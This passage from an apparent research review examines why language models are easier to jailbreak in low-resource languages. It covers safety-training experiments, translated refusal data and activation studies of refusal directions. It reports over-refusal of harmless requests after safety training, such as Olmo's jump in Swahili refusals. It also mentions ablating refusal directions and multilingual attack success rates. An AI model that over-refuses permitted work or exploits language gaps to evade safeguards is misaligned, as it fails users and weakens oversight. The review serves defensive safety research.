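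The single-language runs also test the prediction that safety data in a language should close that language's gap. Latvian examples cut the rate in Latvian from 53.89% to 8.07%, but English examples cut it further, to 6.16%. In Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, English examples also made the model safer than an equal number of examples in the language itself. In German, French, Czech and Slovenian, examples in the language itself worked better.

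Every run had the same starting model and number of examples, so the model seems to learn more from refusals in a language it already handles well, as the pretraining explanation predicts. Uneven data quality could produce the same result, so a researcher read 100 examples per language in machine translation. Every preferred answer was a refusal. The rejected answers were less consistent, with 93 of 100 dangerous in English but only 63 in Latvian. However, the French figure was also 63, and French examples worked almost as well as English ones, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the weak Latvian results.

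### Quantity and leftover safety training

The balanced mixture was twelve times as large as the English one, so the 70B result may be partly due to the amount of data. The mixture of six higher-resource languages provides a partial check. It had six times as much data as the English mixture but no Slavic or Baltic examples, and it reduced the lower-resource rate from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the other six languages doubled the data and reduced the rate to 0.77%. The choice of languages therefore seems to matter as well as the amount of data, but a run with 34,668 English examples would have been a better control.

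Meta had already given both models safety training, which also complicates the test. Deleting the refusal direction stops a model from acting on that training but may not erase what it learned. The removal was also incomplete, since the 8B version gave harmful answers to only 26% of the German questions. Retraining may have restored refusals the models had already learned, which would take far less data than teaching new ones. This is especially plausible at 70B, where the refusals in RefusEU came from Meta's version of the same model the team was retraining.

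The training examples also contained no harmless requests with helpful answers, so a model could do well by refusing everything. The paper doesn't measure over-refusal, but it tests harmless writing tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, with 50 prompts per language. Another model scored how well each answer did the task, from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before retraining, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. The safest small models could therefore barely do these tasks in those languages.

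A result from Neuwinger and colleagues needs the same caution. They ran MultiJail on a public model made by training Meta's 8B chat model on RefusEU. The model gave harmful answers to 0.0% of prompts in English and in the three low-resource languages. RefusEU contains English but none of those three, so the safety training may have transferred extremely well between languages, or the model may refuse almost anything. MultiJail can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no harmless prompts.

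### One multilingual dataset on several models

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests in their own training data. They combined refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages with general instruction data, which made up 73.5% of the mixture. After fine-tuning each model on this mixture, they had it answer the safety prompts several times and paired its better answers with its worse ones for DPO. By then the models rarely gave harmful answers, so for Apertus only 5,088 of the 58,272 DPO pairs concerned harmful requests. The rest mostly taught the model not to refuse harmless ones.

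The table shows each chat model before and after both stages. The first three columns are results on the HarmBench prompts, averaged over 60 languages unless marked as English. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers, English (%) | Harmful answers, all languages (%) | Harmless prompts refused, all languages (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
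| Apertus 8B | 5.5 → 0.9 | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | not given | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.3 → 0.3 | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 → 0.2 | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Olmo's average rate of harmful answers across languages had been 20 percentage points above its English rate, and the difference fell to under 3 points without new pretraining. This strongly supports the safety-training explanation, though Olmo also began refusing many harmless requests. In Swahili, for example, its rate of harmful answers fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. The two Apertus models became safer while refusing fewer harmless requests, so over-refusal cannot explain their improvement.

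The same models wrote the training and test prompts, which may have inflated the measured gains. Llama improved less on MultiJail, which people translated. Its rate of harmful answers there fell from 1.6% to 0.0% in English and from 4.3% to 1.7% in the low-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues also had two judges from a different model family reassess 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama, and both sets of ratings also showed a fall in harmful answers on both prompt sets.

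Sixteen of the 60 test languages did not appear in the safety data. Averaged over these, the share of harmful answers fell after safety training from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama, almost as low as in the languages with safety data. Many of the sixteen have a close relative in that data, such as Bosnian (Croatian and Serbian) or Galician (Portuguese and Spanish). Transfer was weaker in Hausa and Zulu, where Apertus's rates fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% and from 12.4% to 9.7%, respectively. Without those two languages, Apertus's average after training would be about 1.4%.

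Including a language in the training data did not guarantee an improvement. The training set included Amharic, but Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, and it refused none of the harmless Amharic prompts afterwards. These rates leave out unusable answers, so the training may have taught Olmo to write usable Amharic without teaching it to refuse in Amharic.

These experiments have no English-only version, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from having many languages in the data. The gains in languages without any training data suggest that a developer does not need refusals in every language, but they don't show how few languages would be enough.

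### Starting from a model with no safety training

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models that had only been pretrained, which avoids the problem of refusals left over from earlier safety training. After this training, 1.5% of the pretrained Apertus 8B's answers on HarmBench were harmful across languages, almost the same as the 1.4% for the chat version, so the improvement did not require earlier safety training.

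These runs allow a nearly ideal test, because the developers had also fine-tuned the same pretrained models on their own data. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail prompts that drew a harmful answer after each kind of fine-tuning, before any preference training.

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuning data | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Developers' | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
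| Apertus 8B | Neuwinger and colleagues' | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Developers' | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Neuwinger and colleagues' | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Developers' | 0.0 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Neuwinger and colleagues', safety data only | 0.6 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

With the developers' data, the first Apertus model was less safe in languages with fewer web pages. With the multilingual safety data, the same pretrained model was about equally safe at every resource level, so pretraining had not made the original gap unavoidable.

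The results for the other two models are less clear. In Apertus 1.5, the difference between English and the low-resource languages stayed at about 3 percentage points. Olmo's rates roughly halved in the high-resource languages but fell less elsewhere. The rates are also low enough that a few prompts can noticeably change them. For the first Apertus model, the low-resource rates correspond to about 48 and 24 of 945 prompts, and the English rates to 4 and 8 of 315. The two fine-tuning datasets also differ in much more than their languages.

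One multilingual method, MPO, did not help. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes it as training meant to make a model prefer good answers over bad ones as strongly in other languages as in English. A public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with MPO gave harmful answers to 3.9% of the non-English MultiJail prompts, compared with 3.3% for the chat version it started from.

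### How translation changes safety data

Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba usually start by translating English data. Translation can remove the harmful intent from a request. In a test, this error produces one wrong result, but in training it is worse, because pairing a harmless request with a refusal teaches the model to refuse harmless requests in that language.

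The models that write or translate the data also produce some unusable outputs because of their own safety training. When Krasnodębska and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to write harmful questions, 73.8% of its English outputs were unsafe enough to use, compared with 38.8% in Polish and 20.6% in Slovenian. With Mistral Small, a more compliant model, the figures were 97.6%, 97.0% and 71.0%. A developer who keeps only the usable outputs will therefore collect less data in some of the languages that already have the least.

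Neuwinger and colleagues avoided many refusals by separating a request's wording from its harmful content. One model replaces the harmful words with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance, and a second model checks the resulting template. The first model then translates the template, which doesn't contain a complete harmful request, and fills the blanks directly in the target language. Filling them with harmless terms instead produces a matching request that the chatbot should answer, so the chatbot can learn the difference by training on both.

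Professional proofreading is a slower alternative. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes its training requests from XSafety, for which 2,800 requests were machine-translated and then proofread twice by professionals. When a random tenth were later checked, more than 99% passed. But Zhang and colleagues used XSafety as a test set, and it can't fairly test a model that was trained on it.

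Better translation may help more than adding data. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work on Hindi in which quality mattered more than scale. The researchers translated preference data with a very large Llama model, which preserved code, formulas and web links that ordinary translation software corrupted, and then filtered out poor results.

A developer can also leave the training data in English and translate each user's request instead. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this on harmless writing tasks, translating the request into English and the answer back. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B models gave better answers this way than by replying directly, while the 70B models gained little. The method lets a model refuse harmful requests in any language as it would in English, provided the translation preserves the harmful intent.

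### Local references

Even a perfect translation keeps the references of the original, so an English request about an American extremist group is still about an American group in Hindi. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to fix this by paying native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The speakers labelled each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local harm, which depends on a particular culture or history. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, including one in Filipino attacking the right to education of the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines.

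The team used some of these prompts as seeds for training data in six languages, and trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on that data. After fine-tuning and then DPO, harmful answers to the human-written prompts fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but only 32.1% in French. Safety training helped least in one of the languages with the most web text, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found in the same year.

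GPT-4 judged these answers too leniently. On a sample that people also rated, it marked 30.8% of the original model's answers as harmful, while people marked 56.7%. After training, GPT-4 marked 14.4% as harmful and people still marked 30.5%. The human ratings therefore confirmed a large improvement.

Aakanksha and colleagues also trained separate versions on each kind of harm. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got harmful answers after fine-tuning and DPO.

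| Safety data | Local prompts (%) | Global prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on local harms alone worked best, even against global harms. This suggests that models learn something general about harm from local examples, although, oddly, adding global examples made the results worse. With fine-tuning alone, the three versions performed much more similarly, so the advantage of local data may depend on the training method.

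Local references made little difference to how often the attacks worked in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests. Their usual method both inserts a local reference and rewords the request around it, so they made another set of prompts in which only the reference changed. In twelve languages, Apertus 8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of prompts with generic terms and 13.1% when local terms replaced them. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%.

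The local prompts did change which attacks worked. Of the harmful behaviours that either kind of prompt drew out of a model, only 40% to 45% were produced by both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local prompts expose failures that translated prompts miss. However, two sets of generic prompts with different terms might overlap just as little, because changing the terms in a template often changes the result. Without comparing two such sets, the study can't show that culture is responsible.

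*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests that language is a larger obstacle than localisation. In the models it examined, translated and localised prompts in the same language had similar internal representations, and both were only weakly connected to the patterns that mark harm in English. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that local references had a small effect on success rates.

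### The safety data available in Hausa and Swahili

Developers can only train on data that exists. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked 21 public resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, including training data, test sets and collections for detecting hate speech. They checked each language in a collection separately, because a collection said to cover fourteen languages may have only a few hundred unchecked translations in one of them.

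The clearest comparison is UbuntuGuard, which put Hausa and Swahili through the same process. The translated policy documents scored 93.30 for quality in Swahili but 66.37 in Hausa. UbuntuGuard released the Hausa documents even though they fell below its own threshold of 70. Translated conversations scored above 93 in both languages, so the problem was specific to Hausa policy documents.

None of the resources had self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili, and none had even translated examples of self-harm in Hausa. Speakers often use euphemisms for these subjects, so translated English examples are a poor substitute. Some resources were also smaller than they appeared. One was said to have 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 had been released, and four Swahili collections drew on the same pool of tweets.

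The amount of web text did not fully explain these gaps. Of six kinds of harm, native-language data covered four in both French and Swahili, and two in Hausa. Swahili had native data on misinformation, from a project about an election, while French had none. Safety data thus depends partly on what local researchers have chosen to work on, which is one reason the two explanations could make different predictions.

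Onuoha and colleagues suggest that missing data may explain why multi-turn jailbreaks still work in African languages, though they do not claim that one causes the other. The only in-scope multi-turn data they found in Hausa and Swahili was synthetic and machine-translated. Marx and Dunaiski's results cast doubt on this explanation because multi-turn attacks worked at least as well in English, where developers have the most data. In Onuoha and colleagues' audit, one person graded each entry. The audit also covers only public resources, and large developers may have private Hausa data that outsiders cannot check.

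### Why translated training failed in 2024

These successes are hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' experiment, in which balanced, translated safety data helped Llama 2 much less in low-resource languages. The studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has yet tested those differences one at a time.

Leftover safety training can explain only part of the contrast. Shen and colleagues started from a purely pretrained model, while Krasnodębska and colleagues started from models that Meta had already taught to refuse. This could be why a few thousand English examples had such a large effect on the 8B model. But Neuwinger and colleagues got nearly the same result from the pretrained Apertus as from its chat version, so later training can succeed even if the model wasn't already taught to refuse.

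The choice of languages matters more for RefusEU, whose smallest languages are Slovenian, Latvian and Lithuanian. Shen and colleagues used Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu, so success in Latvian is little evidence of what would happen in Kamba. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Hausa and Urdu but used no safety data in either language. Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers still fell from 8.7% to 3.6% in Hausa and from 22.8% to 1.5% in Urdu. The use of easier languages therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though nobody has repeated the training in Igbo or Kamba.

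The remaining explanations are stronger models and better data. Llama 2 seldom gave relevant answers in the low-resource languages, so safety training had little existing ability to build on. Newer models know these languages better. The data also improved. The earlier data was the output of a small translation model, while the later data came from templates that a much larger model translated and another model checked. The Aya experiment succeeded in 2024 with a multilingual model and prompts that originated with native speakers, which suggests that recent models were not essential. However, Aya 23 supported all six languages in the experiment.

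Retraining Llama 2 on the new data would help separate these two causes. In Amharic, Olmo became less safe after training on a sample of the data used for Apertus, whose rate of unsafe responses fell from 31.8% to 1.3%. This suggests that good data alone will not be enough everywhere.

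## How refusal carries over between languages inside a model

Safety training often makes a model refuse more even in languages that weren't in the safety data. Studies of model activations that try to explain this suggest that refusal has two steps, recognising that a request is harmful and then declining it, which may depend on different stages of training.

### A pattern that goes with refusal

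Researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations that tends to accompany refusal, usually the refusal direction mentioned earlier (the average activations for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones). They test whether it affects refusal by strengthening or weakening it while the model runs and counting refusals.

The patterns from two languages can differ in direction and in size. Here is an invented model whose activations contain only two numbers:

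| | Average, harmful prompts | Average, harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Yoruba | (3, 6) | (2, 6) | (1, 0) |

Inside the model, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts points in the same direction in English and Yoruba, so whatever triggers refusal in English could also trigger it in Yoruba. But the difference is only a quarter as large in Yoruba, so harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart.

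### Fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal patterns in real models point in nearly the same direction across languages. They tested this with harmful and harmless English prompts, which they put into 13 other languages using Google Translate. Strengthening the English pattern made the models refuse more in other languages. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, compliance with harmful prompts fell to 0% in most languages, and from more than half to 28% in Yoruba. Patterns taken from German and Thai had comparable effects.

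The table shows how often three unmodified models complied, as a percentage of 572 harmful prompts in each language. The team translated the answers into English, and a guard model classified each one as a refusal or compliance.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
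| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

All three models were weakest in Yoruba, then Korean, then Japanese. The pretraining explanation predicts this kind of agreement, but it could also come from the models receiving the same translations. A language's share of web text doesn't explain the order. Japanese is a high-resource language, but Llama complied far more often in Japanese than in Thai or Arabic. Qwen was not especially safe in Chinese, despite coming from a Chinese company.

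The exact rates depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues ran the same three models on prompts from the same dataset with a different judge. In their test, Llama refused 50.5% of harmful Korean prompts, while Wang and colleagues' figure implies about 71%. For Gemma in Yoruba, Aziz and colleagues found the higher refusal rate, 66.6% against about 43%.

### Recognising harm

The refusal pattern is widely shared across languages, yet the models still comply with harmful prompts in Korean and Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. Harmful prompts that the models answered tended to fall between the two groups.

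Wang and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with the silhouette score. For each prompt this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from prompts of its own kind and b is its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The average score is near 1 if the groups are far apart and near 0 if they overlap. On Llama it was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. But it was 0.32 in Yoruba, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score. Even so, the score can't fully explain which languages are easier to jailbreak, because it is higher for Yoruba than for German.

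A model could also recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different patterns inside models for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the request harmful.

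Aziz and colleagues argue that the main problem in low-resource languages is that the harmfulness pattern is still present but often too weak to trigger a refusal. They built a classifier on the activations, adjusted it using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and strengthened the pattern whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. In six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

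The gap between recognising and refusing harmful prompts is clearest in Qwen's Amharic results. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, and the team strengthened the pattern for those prompts. Qwen still failed to refuse many of them, amounting to 52.1% of all the harmful prompts. In Gemma, by contrast, nearly all the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had missed.

However, a classifier may find signs of harm in the activations even if the model doesn't use them. Aziz and colleagues also calculated their "harmfulness" pattern in much the same way as Wang and colleagues calculated their "refusal" pattern, so neither study cleanly separates the two steps.

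In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) raise the further objection that the harmless prompts in Aziz and colleagues' test were ordinary instructions that look nothing like harmful ones, so a classifier could tell them apart by wording alone. They trained a classifier on English activations and tested it with both easy harmless prompts and harmless prompts worded like harmful requests. The table gives its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) on Qwen2.5 7B.

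| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. So these models seem to represent harm less precisely in low-resource languages. In Amharic, the classifier did little better than chance on the harder test.

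Bad translation could produce the same pattern. To test this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared their spelling with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same (68.6 and 67.6), but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation is therefore a less likely cause, but the test doesn't rule it out. One small model translated in both directions, and a prompt could lose a subtle difference in intent even if its spelling still matched.

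How the model splits text into tokens may matter too. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with about one in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for this and translation quality, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. However, nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested understanding more directly, by asking models to state the harmful goal of each request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could do this for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When they understood a request, they gave harmful answers about as often in those languages as in English (71.0% and 67.9%). When they didn't, they gave harmful answers less often in those languages than in English (53.7%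 and 63.8%). Poor understanding therefore made these models look somewhat safer in those languages than they were. They also had little refusal to carry over from English, where they gave harmful answers to most requests.

### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more on Qwen2.5 14B.

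| Language | Complied with harmful prompts (%) | Separation (silhouette score) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Here the separation score tracks compliance closely, unlike on Llama. But a model can comply without causing harm, and by a separate measure, attacks succeeded on only about 16% of the Belarusian prompts.

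The sharing was also lopsided. The Belarusian pattern closely matched the English one, and strengthening the English pattern cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Changing the Bashkir pattern had almost no effect on refusals in English. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik patterns have no reliable effect in any language is too strong for Tajik, because disrupting its pattern raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The Bashkir pattern's weak effect is unsurprising, since the model refused so few Bashkir prompts that there were few examples to find a pattern in.

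Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 67.0% of harmful prompts in Persian, while a larger model in Ivanova's study refused 8% in Tajik. The studies used different judges, but a gap this large suggests that what a model learns from Persian text may help it little in another script. Machine translation of the prompts could also have contributed to the gap, though Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

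*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* avoided some of this problem by having native speakers correct prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measured how much of the English pattern appeared in each language (25% for Yoruba in the invented example above). Across Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, the figure was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili but only 9.8% in Amharic, where the English pattern was absent, so the internal measure matches the model's behaviour in this case.

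### Training the shared parts

If languages share the parts of a model that produce refusals, training those parts could protect many languages at once. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for individual units that matter for refusal in both English and another language. These made up less than 0.3% of the units in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Disrupting them raised attack success rates in languages other than English by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disrupting the same number of random units changed the rates by less than 1.5 points.

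In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this to connections between units in successive layers. They translated English refusals into the other languages and trained only the parts used for refusal in English, less than 1% of each model. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail prompts that led to a harmful answer before and after training.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
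|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 → 1.3 | 14.6 → 1.3 |
| Chinese | 9.5 → 1.6 | 20.3 → 3.2 |
| Korean | 14.6 → 1.6 | 52.4 → 2.0 |
| Bengali | 20.3 → 4.1 | 49.5 → 10.8 |
| Swahili | 14.6 → 2.9 | 37.8 → 5.7 |

Llama's starting rates vary widely between studies, so the direction of change is more reliable than its size. *Who Transfers Safety?*, which also used GPT-4o as the judge, reports a similarly high average of 35.1% outside English on MultiJail. Neuwinger and colleagues measured only 4.3% in low-resource languages for the same model and test, so they probably judged responses by a very different standard.

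The protection also reached languages outside the training data. Miao and colleagues retrained Gemma five times, leaving out a different language each time. On average, the rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

Training on English refusals alone worked nearly as well as training in all the languages for Gemma, but not for Qwen3 8B. English-only training reduced Gemma's average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and training in all the languages reduced it to 2.3%. Qwen3 8B still gave harmful answers to 23.4% of prompts after English-only training, compared with 8.3% after training in all the languages.

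A control experiment only partly supports the claim that the shared parts are special. When Miao and colleagues trained an equally small set of random connections instead, Gemma and Qwen3 barely improved on MultiJail, as the claim predicts. But Llama's rate fell from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% when they trained the shared parts. For Llama, the training data seems to have mattered more than which connections were trained.

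The trained models did not become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals fell slightly for Gemma and Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. The multilingual check used general-knowledge questions, which rarely sound dangerous, so it would not show whether the models refuse harmless Swahili prompts that do.

### What this means for the two explanations

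Both explanations could be partly right. A model's ability to recognise harm in a language may depend on how well it learned that language in pretraining, while safety training teaches it to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, in a way that carries over between many languages. If so, a developer could get a model to refuse harmful requests in Korean largely by training it on refusals in other languages, but might need to train it on more Bashkir text of every kind before refusals would work in Bashkir.

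Researchers have measured the shared pattern, the weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, and the effect of strengthening the pattern. It is an inference that pretraining causes the weaker separation, because none of these studies changed a model's pretraining data or compared its activations before and after its first safety training. Miao and colleagues compared Llama's activations before and after their own training and found that the shared parts became more active and more consistent across languages, but Meta had already trained that model to refuse. Safety training mostly in English might also cause the weaker separation, by pushing harmful and harmless prompts apart mainly in English. German's separation score on Llama was less than half the English score, even though German is a high-resource language, and this result fits the safety-training explanation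 better than it fits a shortage of text.

Miao and colleagues report that the more pretraining text a language has, the more the shared parts behave as they do in English. This supports the pretraining explanation, but it is only a correlation. A better test would measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in a model that has only been pretrained. If they already overlapped more in Yoruba than in English, later safety work could not be the original cause.

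The amount of sharing also varies between models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models into smaller features and compared those most closely linked to harmful and safe answers in eight languages. English shared the fewest features with other languages, which is hard to reconcile with the broad reach of its refusal pattern, though they compared only the top five features of each kind. In Llama and Qwen, the features linked to safe answers were more widely shared than those linked to harmful ones. This suggests the opposite of their conclusion that refusal transfers less easily than harm detection in those models. They leave open whether pretraining, safety training or the models' design causes the differences.

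None of this explains the English reversal. If models recognise harm best in English and refuse in the same way in every language, English should be the safest language, as it nearly always was in Wang and colleagues' table. A model that is weakest in English must differ at some point after it recognises harm, perhaps by needing stronger signs of harm before it refuses in English. This explanation remains a guess, because none of the activation studies included Grok, which has the clearest reversal.

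## What developers do differently

Developers decide which languages their red teams test in, which languages they train their filters on, and how readily their models refuse requests in general. Any of these decisions could change which language a model is easiest to jailbreak in. Developers publish little about them, even in system cards, the long safety reports they release with new models.

### What developers disclose about languages

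Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes one group of tests in which Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, along with harmless requests about similarly sensitive subjects. The table shows the pooled results for three models. In the "request alone" columns, the model received only the request. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, the model also receives standing instructions that include safety rules.

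| Model | Harmful answers, request alone (%) | Harmful answers, claude.ai (%) | Harmless requests refused, request alone (%) | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The standing instructions cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers by a factor of eleven, so outside researchers who send requests without them are testing a setup quite different from the one most users get.

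Pooling the results could hide a large gap between languages. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, all of Fable 5.1's harmful answers could have come from one language. The rate in that language would then be 37% with the request alone (7 × 5.33) and 3.3% on claude.ai. The real gap is probably much smaller, but the pooled figures can't show its size or which language is weakest. The tests also included no low-resource languages, so they couldn't reveal a weakness in Swahili or Bengali.

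OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, names no languages in its sections on training, model safety and jailbreaks. OpenAI took some of its hardest test conversations from real use, so they may well include several languages. For one set of jailbreak tests, other AI models wrote the attacks, and half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which checks whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks. But if the attackers wrote only in English, the test doesn't measure how well Astra resists attacks in other languages, such as Javanese.

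| Developer | Languages in safety training | Languages in safety tests | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) | Undisclosed in its account of training | Seven for single requests; none named for longer conversations | Pooled only for single requests |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Undisclosed in its account of training | None named for model safety or jailbreaks | None for model safety or jailbreaks |
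| Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Other researchers' papers provide limited evidence about the remaining developers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) write in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that Google and Alibaba emphasise both wide language coverage and rigorous safety training for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Of the five non-English languages tested in the paper, Meta officially supports only Thai in Llama 3.3. However, official support doesn't show how much safety work a developer did in a language.

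Outside testers sometimes cover more languages than the seven Anthropic covers. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes tests in 18 languages.

### How these choices could change the weakest language

Suppose one company red-teams in English, German and Japanese because most of its customers are there, and a competitor that sells mainly in India red-teams in Hindi and Bengali. Each patches the jailbreaks its testers find. Even if the two models had identical pretraining, the first would probably be easier to jailbreak in Bengali and the second in Japanese. The languages in which each model is most vulnerable would not have to be those with the least text on the web.

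Testing only in English has a less predictable effect. Safety training usually balances refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones, and a developer that sees only English scores will adjust that balance for English. In other languages, the model may then refuse too often or too rarely. If the developers didn't check German or Dutch, this could explain why Apertus 70B refused far more harmless prompts in English than in German, while Llama 3.3 refused more in Dutch than in English.

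A generally permissive policy would make a model less safe everywhere, but it wouldn't by itself change which language is weakest. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, it would lower the model's general safety, θ. Take an invented model that gives a safe answer with probability σ(4) in English and σ(2) in Swahili, and reduce θ by 1 (with α = 1):

| | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) |
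|---|---|---|
| English | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Swahili | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The gap between the languages grows from about 10 points to 22, but English is still safer. For English to become less safe than other languages, the permissive training would have to affect English more than it affects them, as it may have done in Grok.

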